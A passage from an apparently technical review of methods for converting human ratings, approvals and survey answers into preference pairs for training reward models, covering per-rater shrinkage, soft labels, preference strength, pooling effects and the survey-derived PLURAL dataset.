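In practice, a researcher would use all of a person's ratings, which in PRISM means about 49 on average but far fewer for some people. Rescaling also assumes that everyone feels equally strongly about the responses they saw. Ben may avoid the ends of the slider out of habit, or he may have found the responses similar. If he found them similar, dividing by his small standard deviation turns trivial differences into apparent preferences. A researcher can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right, especially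 in PRISM, where people rarely rated the same responses.

### PEBS

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, offers a more cautious correction. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts from a pooled reward model and estimates how each participant turns that model's scores into ratings:

rating = α × r + β + error

Here r is the reward model's score for a response. The offset β is the rating the participant gives to a response that scores zero, so it is higher for people who rate everything generously. The slope α is how many points their rating rises when the score rises by 1, so it is higher for people who spread their ratings out.

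A researcher could estimate both numbers from each participant's ratings alone, but someone with six ratings might appear generous only because they happened to see six good answers. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the average for all participants, a step that statisticians call shrinkage. For the slope, the formula is:

adjusted α = ω × (participant's own α) + (1 − ω) × (average α), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

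Here, τ² measures how much slopes really vary between people, and V measures the uncertainty in this participant's slope. V falls as the participant gives more ratings, so ω rises towards 1 and their own data counts for more. PEBS adjusts the offset in the same way, using separate values of τ² and V.

Raj estimates that offsets in PRISM vary between participants with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and that individual ratings typically miss the prediction by about 23.5. With these figures, the formula gives an ω for the offset of about 0.56 for someone with six ratings and 0.91 for someone with 49. If the average offset were 60 and a participant's own ratings suggested 75, PEBS would use about 68 after six ratings and 74 after 49.

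Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting unseen ratings. With one slope and one offset for everyone, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 25.5 points on the 100-point scale. Separate estimates for each person, without shrinkage, cut it to 23.7, and PEBS cut it to 23.3, 8.6% below the error with one shared line. The gain fell to 5.9% in a harder test that held out whole conversations. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups people into learned types, did better on that test, with a gain of 8.1%.

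Shrinkage helps most when people have given few ratings. PEBS began to beat the shared line at five ratings per person, whereas separate estimates without shrinkage matched it only at 20. At around three ratings, PEBS did worse than the shared line, so Raj advises using it instead of PEBS until a person has given five.

PEBS improves predictions of ratings, but it can't improve predictions of which response a person prefers. If a participant's slope is positive, a response with a higher score always gets a higher predicted rating. The reward model picked the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs with or without PEBS. Most of the improvement in predicted ratings came from the offset, which cancels out when one of a person's ratings is subtracted from another. The slope does matter for a tie threshold, because it shows how many points on Ben's slider are worth 10 on Ana's.

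However, the slope also depends on whether a participant agrees with the reward model, not just on how they use the slider. Suppose the model gives high scores to answers that favour immigration, and a participant who opposes it uses the whole slider and rates those answers low. Their ratings will barely rise, or will even fall, as the model's scores rise, so their slope will be low or negative. PEBS would then treat a political disagreement as an unusual way of using the slider and move the participant towards the average.

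This matters most for people with unusual views and few ratings. Raj reports that shrinkage helped 71.9% of participants and hurt 28.1%, and warns that it could affect under-represented groups most if their members tend to give fewer ratings. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters separately where decisions depend on people with extreme but genuine habits.

Scale use in PRISM seems to be mostly a personal habit, so researchers can't avoid the problem by making one correction for each demographic group. Raj compared participants' slopes and offsets with six characteristics, including age, region and education. The only reliable link was between gender and the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

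### Labels that keep the size of the gap

A tie threshold turns a gradual difference into an all-or-nothing one. At a threshold of 10, Ana's 8-point gap between A and B counts as a tie, while her 11-point gap between A and C counts as much as her 67-point gap between A and D. Soft labels avoid this by recording a probability instead of a winner. For example, they might give Ana a 60% chance of preferring A to B and a 97% chance of preferring A to D.

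The model then learns to match these probabilities, so a label of 60% trains it to leave only a small gap between the two responses' scores. An ordinary label acts like a probability of 100%, so training always rewards a wider gap, even when the participant could hardly tell the responses apart.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used soft labels in a study of simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum. They showed 62 people pairs of videos side by side and asked them to rate each pair from 0, the strongest preference for the left-hand video, to 10, the strongest preference for the right. They converted each rating x into a probability that the left-hand video was better:

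probability = 0.9 − 0.08x

A rating of 0 therefore becomes a 90% chance that the left-hand video was better, a rating of 5 becomes 50%, and a rating of 10 becomes 10%. A rating of 8 becomes 26%, which means a 74% chance that the right-hand video was better. The probabilities stop at 10% and 90% to allow for mistakes, and because a label of 0% or 100% would imply an infinite difference in quality under the formula used.

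In the pendulum task, people's ratings generally agreed with the task's built-in measure of success, and agreed slightly more when people expressed a stronger preference. This suggests that preference strength contains some useful information. But the experiment tested a whole learning method, so it doesn't show how much the soft labels contributed.

Participants in that study rated the difference between two videos directly. PRISM participants rated each response separately, so a researcher has to decide what probability a gap of 8 points represents. The researcher could divide the gap by a constant and use the result in the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the difference in scores. Dividing by 20 gives the 60% and 97% for Ana above, while dividing by 10 would give 69% and more than 99%. Bewley and Lecue, who used a computer program in place of human judges, avoided a similar choice by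 giving it only three labels (90%, 50% and 10%). Finer labels would have required them to assume how differences in quality translate into strength of preference.

Soft labels don't correct for differences in how people use the scale either. With the same constant of 20, Ben's 15-point gap between A and D becomes 68% and Ana's gap becomes 97%, although the gap is about two and a half standard deviations for both. To treat them alike, a researcher has to rescale the ratings before calculating the probabilities.

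### Converting approvals into pairs

Some surveys ask people only whether they approve or disapprove of something. In *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022) converted such answers into pairs during the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil. Visitors to their French website saw four to six of 120 policy proposals at a time and could approve, disapprove or abstain. They then ranked some of the proposals they had approved.

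The researchers left out abstentions and assumed that a participant prefers each proposal they approved to each one they rejected, even if the two appeared on different screens. Someone who approves of A and B and disapproves of C and D therefore supplies four pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. These ratings don't show whether the participant prefers A to B, or C to D.

This method produces many pairs from few answers. A person who approves of 20 proposals and disapproves of 10 gives 30 answers but supplies 200 pairs, so the pairs overlap even more than those from ratings. The number of pairs also depends on how readily a person approves of proposals. Someone who approves of 28 and disapproves of 2 supplies 56 pairs, and someone who approves of all 30 supplies none.

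Approvals accounted for about 90% of the French pairs, but Navarrete and colleagues used only the rankings in their main analysis, partly because the approvals would have swamped them. They then checked whether the two sources put the proposals in a similar order overall. The correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was only 0.30 in France and 0.38 in Brazil. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.30 means that the two sources differ on which of two proposals is more popular roughly 35% of the time.

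Some of that disagreement may be noise. When French participants ranked the same two proposals more than once, they put them in the same order 79% of the time. But the two questions also measure different things. A proposal to use 100% renewable energy came first in France by approvals and twelfth by rankings, probably because many people supported it without making it a priority. A model trained on the approval pairs would learn which proposals people find acceptable, while one trained on the rankings would learn which of the acceptable proposals they want most.

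Comparing answers from different screens is reasonable here because every proposal addresses the same question of what the next government should do. With chatbot responses, a researcher should compare approvals, like ratings, only among responses to the same prompt.

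## What pairs keep of the ratings and what they lose

When a participant rates one answer 82 and another 71, the researcher infers that she would choose the first, although she was never asked to choose between them. The resulting pair records which answer she rated higher but not the 11-point gap. How much the inference and the missing gap matter depends on how closely ratings match direct choices and on what the researcher will use the pairs for.

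### Ratings and direct choices

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca, an early open language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw two answers together and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments for each answer and each pair, then converted the ratings into pairwise preferences. These matched the direct choices for only 40.6% of the pairs.

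| Ratings and direct comparisons | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Favour the same answer | 27% |
| Both give a tie | 13% |
| One gives a tie and the other a winner | 45% |
| Favour opposite answers | 14% |

Most of the mismatches involve a tie. Ties are common on a seven-point scale, especially here, where about 80% of the answers scored above 4. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time.

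Some of the disagreement arises because different people did the rating and the comparing. To measure this, Bansal and colleagues checked how often a fourth worker's comparison matched the verdict of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives about 63%, so switching from ratings to comparisons produced roughly as much disagreement as switching to another person. However, the second figure is slightly inflated because combining three workers on each side should have raised agreement, so the format probably made some difference too.

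A follow-up suggests that seeing the answers together is part of that difference. Workers rated both answers in a pair on the same screen, using the same 1 to 7 scale as before. Across 500 comparisons, these ratings gave a different result from the single ratings 58% of the time. People may notice different things when they can compare answers. In one example, those who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the dense answer alone marked it down for ignoring the instructions.

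PRISM participants saw the answers to each message together, so their ratings are more like side-by-side ratings. They still might not match direct choices, because Bansal and colleagues compared side-by-side ratings only with ratings of single answers.

The format people used to judge answers also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared answers, the model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate against an older OpenAI model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A model that does well on held-out pairs derived from ratings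 may therefore do less well when people choose directly between answers.

Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019), in *Simple Surveys*, had the same people rate items and compare pairs. Participants judged how safe streets looked, how likeable paintings were or how funny short animal clips were, with 100 items in each category. In three groups, each person rated 80 items and then compared 20 pairs. One group rated with a yes-or-no question, one with a five-point scale and one with a slider from 1 to 100. A fourth group only made comparisons, 80 for learning and 20 for testing. Each format had 46 to 50 people in each category. An algorithm like those that recommend films then used the 80 answers to predict each person's 20 comparisons.

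The slider gave the best predictions in all three categories. The five-point scale and the comparisons came next, about equally good, and the yes-or-no question came last. For the animal clips, slider ratings predicted 85% of comparisons correctly. That is a much better match than Bansal and colleagues found, even though about a third of the test pairs included at least one clip the person hadn't rated.

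The slider has an advantage in this test because someone who rates 80 clips implicitly orders up to 3,160 pairs of them, while someone who makes 80 comparisons orders only 80. The advantage is smaller in a chatbot survey, where four ratings yield only six pairs. But the slider took 40% to 80% longer per question than the other formats.

The formats ranked differently when Sengupta and colleagues predicted the group's preferences instead of each person's. They rescaled the slider and five-point ratings person by person, averaged the ratings of each item, and tested the resulting ranking against everyone's pooled comparisons. The yes-or-no question and the slider did best, and comparisons did worst. The researchers think that yes-or-no answers mostly miss personal quirks, which matter little to a group ranking. Comparisons may also have done poorly because there were too few of them, since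 50 people making 80 comparisons each produce only 4,000 for 4,950 possible pairs.

People can judge a picture in seconds, so these results may not carry over to paragraphs about abortion. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) provides a closer test because it uses PRISM's own responses. The researchers took 100 prompts from PRISM's unguided conversations, with two responses to each, and presented them to 94 people in the United States who hadn't taken part in the original conversations. About half read the responses, and the rest heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Everyone rated both responses on a slider like PRISM's, then picked one or declared a tie.

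Readers' two ratings differed by an average of 3.3 points when they declared a tie and 41.7 points (median 34) when they picked a winner. People gave the ratings and the choice together, so they could easily keep the two consistent, but the figures still help with setting a tie threshold. A threshold of 10 points would remove the typical tie and keep the typical choice, though the averages don't show how many real choices it would also remove. Listeners picked winners on smaller gaps (median 20), so a threshold chosen for readers would discard more of the listeners' preferences.

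The researchers used no values-guided or controversy-guided conversations and screened out offensive material. On contested topics, participants may firmly prefer one of two well-written answers that they rated almost the same.

Readers' average rating was within half a point of the original PRISM participants' average. Two groups can give the same average rating while preferring opposite answers, so this doesn't show that outsiders could replace the original participants. The readers also disagreed considerably among themselves, and differences between the responses explained only about 24% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between people and from noise. This is a reason to average over more people when training a pooled model, but a personalised model should learn some of the variation that averaging removes.

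As groups, the readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. They agreed more often when both groups had clear favourites, so much of the mismatch came from close pairs. Even so, preference pairs collected from readers are a poor guide to what people will prefer from a voice assistant.

### Strength of preference

Suppose 100 participants rate two answers, A and B, to a question about abortion. Sixty find both middling and slightly prefer A. The other 40 dislike A and think B is excellent.

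| | Rating from 60 participants | Rating from 40 participants | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 55 | 20 | 41 |
| Answer B | 50 | 90 | 66 |

A wins 60% of the pairs, so a pooled preference model scores it above B, even though B's mean rating is 25 points higher. Each pair counts equally, whether it comes from the majority's mild preference for A or the minority's strong preference for B.

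Setting the tie threshold looks like routine data cleaning, but it can change which answer a pooled model prefers. At a threshold of 0, A wins 60% of the pairs. At a threshold of 10, the majority's 5-point gaps count as ties, and if the researcher drops them, B wins every remaining pair. Soft labels also favour B. Dividing each gap by 20 and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 56% chance of being preferred by each member of the majority but only a 3% chance for each member of the minority, for an average of 35%.

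Losing the size of the gap between two ratings does no harm here if the goal is to predict which answer each participant would pick. The strength of a preference matters when everyone must receive the same answer. It also matters within one person's data, because a model that gets better at one kind of answer may get worse at another.

The second case is the basis of the impossibility result by Whitfill and Slocum. Imagine two chatbots that differ on just two prompts. The first gives better medical advice, and the second writes a better wedding toast. Two people agree on which answer is better each time, but one cares more about the advice and the other about the toast. Their pairs are identical, so any method that learns only from pairs must choose the same chatbot for both, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

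The Bradley–Terry model assigns sizes to preferences, but it bases them on how often people choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and would also prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The model gives both improvements a similarly large score difference, although the safer advice matters far more.

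Their alternative is to ask people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another. Five workers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, which reportedly took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing between the answers. The researchers then modified DPO so that the difference between two answers' scores had to match the stated amount.

They tested the idea in three experiments. The first used pairs of simple models that differed on only three prompts, so workers could judge the individual answers and then say which whole model they preferred. Over 401 cases, training on amounts favoured the model the worker preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for standard DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and standard DPO did so 33% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100% because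 either result counted as correct when a worker had no preference. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about what matters to the person who gave them.

In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced people and supplied exact differences in quality. Training on those differences gave a 50% higher average reward than training on winners alone. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than standard DPO after 14,000. People can't state their preferences this precisely, so the result shows what preference strength could add if a survey measured it without error.

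The third experiment trained a language model on the workers' real answers, and the gains were smaller.

| Test | Standard DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighting each pair by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
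| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts barely changed the model's accuracy, but it shifted which pairs the model got right towards those that people said mattered more, partly by making the model worse on style. The weighted test also favours this method because it scores the model on the kind of information it was trained on. Both versions remained close to chance on ordinary preference pairs, so the first experiment is stronger evidence for collecting amounts than this one.

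### Comparing ratings across people

Averaging the ratings in the abortion example assumes that a point means the same thing to everyone. The 40 participants who gave 20 and 90 may feel strongly, or they may just use more of the slider, in which case their 90 could mean the same as another participant's 70.

Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of the problem by aiming to satisfy only the model's developer, rather than to add up a population's preferences. But they pool dollar amounts from several workers, and a worker with little money may offer less for the same improvement. They therefore divide each worker's amounts by that worker's standard deviation, which again assumes that everyone feels equally strongly overall. The adjusted amounts form a smooth distribution with a single peak. They take this as a sign that pooling causes no serious problem, though such a distribution could still combine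 people for whom the same amount reflects different strengths of preference.

A researcher can learn something from the size of ratings even if they aren't perfectly comparable. In the abortion example, the majority's preferences for A add up to 60 × 5 = 300 points, and the minority's preferences for B add up to 40 × 70 = 2,800. B stays ahead unless one of the majority's points is worth more than about nine of the minority's. The standard deviations of Ana's and Ben's ratings differ by a factor of 4.5, so a difference in scale use as large as theirs wouldn't change the result. A habit of rating everything high or low wouldn't change it either.

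Other cases are much less secure. If the majority preferred A by 20 points and the minority preferred B by 35, the totals would be 1,200 for A and 1,400 for B. B would lose its lead if each of the majority's points were worth 17% more than each of the minority's. Before relying on average ratings, a researcher can work out how much people's scales would have to differ to change the winner, and then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

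Even if ratings were perfectly comparable between people, we would still have to decide how much influence each person should have. Pairs give everyone who rated the two answers an equal vote, while ratings give more influence to people with stronger feelings, which may be fair when one answer would seriously harm them. But if participants knew that their ratings would shape a shared chatbot, someone who mildly preferred A could gain influence by exaggerating, rating A 100 and B 1.

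### How often pooling changes the ranking

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters for real survey answers in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They argue that a model serving everyone should rank responses by the average score that different types of people would give (the average reward). They prove that this ranking can't be recovered from anonymous pairs, and that a model trained on pooled pairs follows the Borda count instead.

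To see how often the two rankings differ, the researchers used 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. Because nobody in these surveys had compared pairs of answers, they inferred each group's rewards from the share who picked each option. They assumed that these shares follow the formula for the first choice in the Plackett–Luce model, which makes an option's reward the logarithm of its share, plus a constant. If 50% of a group pick one option and 10% pick another, the rewards differ by ln(50/10), or about 1.6, and a member of the group has a 50/60, or 83%, chance of preferring the first.

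The following made-up example shows how the two rankings can part ways.

| | Group with 60% of people | Group with 40% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Share picking option X | 50% | 1% |
| Share picking option Y | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of preferring X to Y | 83% | 3% |
| Reward of X minus reward of Y | 1.6 | −3.4 |

Across both groups, X has a 51% chance of beating Y in a pairwise comparison. But Y's average reward is 0.4 higher, because the smaller group's inferred dislike of X outweighs the larger group's liking for it.

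In one Pew question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When every option was equally likely to appear in a comparison, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice of each group. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, which was the top choice among Republicans.

The Borda ranking also depends on which responses a researcher compares. In the earlier euthanasia example, the balanced answer came first because it beat the hostile one every time. That result holds if the hostile answer makes up a third of the responses drawn for comparison, but the favourable answer comes first if the hostile answer makes up less than a tenth. The ranking changes even though nobody's opinion has, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions wouldn't fix this.

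Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals by changing how often each survey option appeared in comparisons, without removing any option. The ranking could change in 306 of the 1,519 questions (20%), and the top option could change in 136 (9%). In half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23 percentage points of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. For a question with four options, that could mean drawing one of them 48% of the time instead of 25%.

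For the other 80% of questions, no such change altered the order. The researchers also found that the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking in most cases. They suggest that the political groups often answered similarly, so pooling would distort little. The problem therefore affects only some questions, at least when people are divided only by party. Splitting them by religion or age might reveal more disagreement, and contested questions may be affected more than Pew's full mix of topics.

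The average reward in this study is uncertain because the surveys didn't measure how strongly anyone felt. If 90% of a group pick an option, the formula gives it a high reward even if they all barely prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum raise the same objection to inferring strength of preference from how often people choose something. Rare answers also have a large effect on the average. In the made-up example, raising X's share in the smaller group from 1% to 3% would put X ahead on average reward as well. So when the two rankings differ, the average reward isn't necessarily the better guide to what people want.

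A pooled 60 to 40 split can reflect either firm disagreement or shared indecision, and recording who made each choice would help to tell them apart. If each person made the comparison twice, without remembering the first time, undecided people would give the same answer about 52% of the time and people with firm preferences would do so every time. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much people's preferences differ and to correct DPO accordingly.

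The correction is only approximate. A DPO-style method can learn the average reward exactly if it has enough data and a label from every type of person on every pair. But the researchers prove that with more than three types, any such method must ignore every pair on which the types disagree, which could be most pairs on contested topics. They suggest training a personalised reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, and using the averages to relabel the pairs. This again requires comparing scores across people, because the averages are meaningful only if the models' scores share a scale.

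### People who can't decide

The methods so far assume that each participant has a definite preference, even if a survey measures it badly. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) considers people who hold several priorities and can't always reconcile them. It distinguishes indifference, when nothing important separates two options, from conflict, when strong reasons favour each.

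In Flanigan and Si's model, a person adds up the reasons for each option separately. Suppose a participant who cares about honesty and kindness compares two replies to someone considering leaving their church. One reply is frank but harsh, and the other is gentle but evasive. The reasons for the first add up to 0.40 and those for the second to 0.35. If the replies differed only in a comma, the totals might be 0.02 and 0.01. The totals are close in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would predict nearly even odds for each. Flanigan and Si also look at the sum of the two totals. A sum of 0.75 with a small difference indicates conflict, while 0.03 indicates indifference.

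Two replies can get close ratings for different reasons. A participant might give them 60 and 58 because both are dull, or because each does something important that the other fails to do. The ratings alone can't distinguish these cases, and a tie threshold treats them the same way.

Indecision seems to be common in hard moral choices. Flanigan and Si analysed interviews from an earlier study in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. One person, weighing 10 more years for a parent against 20 for someone without dependants, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The broad list of signs included hedging, which people often do when thinking aloud, so the count may overstate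 how many were undecided.

To estimate how much forced choices worsen an algorithm's decisions, the researchers simulated 40 people who each weighted five features of the candidates differently. When a simulated person was undecided, they fell back on one of three habits. A learning algorithm with no information about these habits then estimated each person's weights. The table shows how much worse the algorithm's decisions were than the best available, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options.

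| What the person did when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The algorithm usually made nearly the right decision, but it occasionally made a bad one. It also got the weights wrong, by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their most important priority, for instance, it overestimated how much they cared about it. Errors in the weights matter if a researcher wants to describe someone's values as well as predict their choices.

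Letting people say they were undecided helped considerably. With a moderate amount of indecision, an algorithm that used these answers estimated the weights accurately after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 0.16 when people always chose and the algorithm had an exact model of how they did so, and 0.34 when it discarded the undecided answers. Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted added almost nothing to a simple "can't decide". An undecided answer shows that the reasons on each side are close in weight, or that there are few reasons at all. This is an argument against dropping ties if participants reported them, but not if the researcher inferred them from close ratings.

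The simulations probably overstate the benefit. They assume that people report indecision honestly, but real participants might claim to be undecided to avoid thinking. The algorithm also chose each question to be as informative as possible, which a survey can't do when participants write their own prompts. When the simulated people were undecided about almost everything, forced choices sometimes worked better, but only under the assumption that people resolve their indecision exactly as the algorithm models it.

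Some priorities can't appear in comparisons because they concern how a system behaves across many cases. For example, a participant may want a chatbot to argue for each side of the immigration debate equally often, but have no reason to prefer either side's answer in any single comparison. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of individual decisions can't reveal some priorities of this kind, however many comparisons a person makes. In one of their examples, someone cares mostly about equal treatment and only slightly about favouring their family. An algorithm that learns from this person's choices detects only the second priority and always favours the family.

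Ratings of individual responses have the same limitation. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities and using these to interpret their comparisons, but they haven't yet tested this on real participants. In PRISM, what people said they valued in a chatbot was only weakly related to what they later said had influenced their choices, so stated priorities would need checking too.

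## Turning fixed-choice survey answers into pairs of written responses

In PLURAL, language models write pairs of responses to fit a person's survey answers, and the person never sees them. This approach can include people whom chatbot studies miss. PRISM has nine participants from Japan, one from Malaysia and none from Zimbabwe, while PLURAL has 100 from each country. But *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) notes that survey answers are positions on an ordered scale, not rankings of alternatives.

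### The survey and the sample

Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. Between 2017 and 2022, trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Most national samples had at least 1,200 people.

The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups of related items and kept the groups about what people ought to do, such as whether children should be obedient. They excluded beliefs about the world, such as whether elections are rigged, and basic convictions about reality, such as belief in God. PLURAL therefore leaves out some of the most direct evidence about religion, including how often people attend services. Two researchers labelled the groups independently and agreed on 79.7% of them. They kept 35 groups that at least one of them had marked as qualifying,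 then added six after discussion, for a total of 41.

To limit the cost, they used 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population on sex, age and education. Only one of the countries, Zimbabwe, is in Africa, and none is Arab. In simulations, 100 people were enough to reproduce each country's demographic mix closely, but the researchers didn't run the same test on opinions. If half a country supports something, the share of supporters in a random sample of 100 can easily fall anywhere from 40% to 60%.

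### Writing the triplets

For each respondent and question group, the researchers gave a language model the person's demographic profile, the questions and the person's answers. They picked the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so that no single model's style would dominate. The model wrote five triplets at once, each with a realistic request for advice, a preferred response arguing for the respondent's view and a dispreferred response arguing for a view they had rejected.

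These first responses were terse, so a second prompt expanded each one into a typical chatbot answer. This prompt contained only the request and the position to defend, not the respondent's profile or survey answers, so the extra arguments came from the model.

One of the published triplets belongs to a Brazilian woman in her fifties:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Profile | Woman aged 50–59 with lower secondary education, in a Brazilian city of 100,000 to 500,000 people |
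| Survey answer | Probably that she would never join an unofficial strike |
| Prompt | Her co-workers may strike unofficially over safety after two accidents in a month. She fears losing her job and asks what to do. |
| Preferred response | Don't join, because you could be fired. Report the hazards through official channels. |
| Dispreferred response | Staying silent is dangerous too. Management can't fire everyone, so organise with your co-workers. |

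The survey answer is a guess, because the researchers published only the profile and the triplet. But respondents to the survey choose whether they have joined, might join or would never join such strikes, and the preferred response fits "would never join".

Even if the guess is right, her answer is weak evidence of which response she would prefer. Two accidents in a month might change her mind about striking, or she might want a chatbot to set out both options and leave the decision to her. PLURAL can't represent that second preference, because the researchers told the model to "take sides" and avoid sounding neutral. Because of the same instruction, a respondent who rates the justifiability of abortion at 5 on a ten-point scale still gets a preferred response that argues firmly for a position. Respondents who answer 1 and 3 may get equally forceful responses, so these pairs lose information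 about strength of preference, just as pairs from ratings do.

The generated text also contains clues, unrelated to values, about which response is preferred. The preferred response to the Brazilian woman refers to "the position you've shared", although she only asked a question. The phrase probably leaked from the expansion prompt. In both triplets published in full, the preferred response is also longer, about twice as long in the second. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but if preferred responses are longer across the dataset, a model could learn to write longer answers instead of learning anyone's values.

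The size of the dataset is unclear. Two thousand respondents, 41 question groups and five triplets per group make 410,000 triplets, but Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 and don't explain the difference. Their training figures support the lower number. After they removed long prompts and set aside 5% of the data for validation, the five countries they used for testing had between 17,400 and 18,884 training triplets each. Adding back the 5% and scaling up to 20 countries gives about 385,000.

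Each respondent has up to 205 triplets, but these come from only 41 sets of answers. All five triplets from a question group should therefore stay on the same side of the split between context and target pairs, as should pairs that share a rating.

### Checking the pairs against the survey

The researchers read 50 triplets and judged that 98% followed the respondent's answers. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. They also found a few cultural mistakes, such as Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

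The second published triplet contains a different kind of mistake. The respondent's profile describes an Indian man over 60 with less than a primary education who lives in a city of at least 100,000 people, but the generated prompt makes him a rice farmer whose family has worked the same village land for generations. The model may have filled in a stereotype of an older Indian man with little schooling. The researchers had told it to use the profile to personalise both the prompt and the responses, which invites such guesses.

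In a larger check, the researchers tested whether the rewriting preserved differences between countries. They trained a simple classifier to predict the country of each of 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the generated pairs, compared with 20% for guessing.

The researchers used software to convert each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each pair, they subtracted the dispreferred response's numbers from the preferred one's, then averaged the differences for each person. The subtraction cancels details that appear in both responses, such as a place name, but not those that appear in only one. The profile given to the writing model included the respondent's country, so part of the 78.0% may reflect the model's assumptions about Indians or Brazilians.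 Regenerating the pairs without the country in the profile would show how much.

The pairs also preserved the amount of variation within each country. The researchers measured the distance between every two respondents from the same country, first using their survey answers and then using their pairs. After they put both on a common scale, the two sets of distances differed by about 5% of the average distance. However, shuffling the pairs among a country's respondents would not change this result, so it doesn't show that the pairs match the right people.

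The accuracy of PLURAL's labels for individuals is unknown because Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask people to judge pairs generated from their own survey answers. A researcher could test this by giving new participants the survey, generating pairs from their answers, and asking which response they prefer without revealing the label.

### Training models on the pairs

Agarwal and colleagues instead tested whether the pairs could move a model towards a country's values. They used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 for each of the five countries. Each version then answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to share bonuses equally or by merit.

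The dilemmas come from a benchmark based on GLOBE, a study that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions using answers from more than 17,300 middle managers. An LLM judge rated the models' answers on the same dimensions from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's GLOBE scores. Training on PLURAL cut the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original Llama which country the user came from cut it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Putting the country's GLOBE scores in the prompt didn't reliably help, even though the answers were compared with those same scores.

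To test whether the survey answers mattered, the researchers ran the same two writing steps on PersonaHub, a collection of invented personas. With about 5,000 triplets from each source, the persona data cut the error for India by 7.0% and PLURAL cut it by 18.1%. This suggests that real answers add something, but the personas were a weak substitute for Indian respondents because the researchers selected any persona containing the text "india", which would also match a British historian of India or someone from Indiana. A fairer comparison would use the same survey respondents with and without their answers.

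The five trained models were also far more alike than the five countries. On average, two countries' GLOBE scores differ by 0.494 points per dimension, while two trained models' scores differ by 0.089, or 18% as much. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses without using the dispreferred ones, kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. DPO had only one pass, so 23% is the fairer figure to compare with its 18%.

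This similarity makes the fall in error less impressive. India's error fell by 0.361 points, from 1.304 to 0.943. Two trained models typically differ by only 0.089, so replacing the Indian model with the Japanese or Brazilian one would typically change the error by no more than that. Training on another country's data would therefore probably have produced most of India's improvement, although the researchers don't report trying this. The remaining error is also nearly twice the usual difference between two countries, and some of it may come from comparing managers' questionnaire answers with an LLM judge's ratings.

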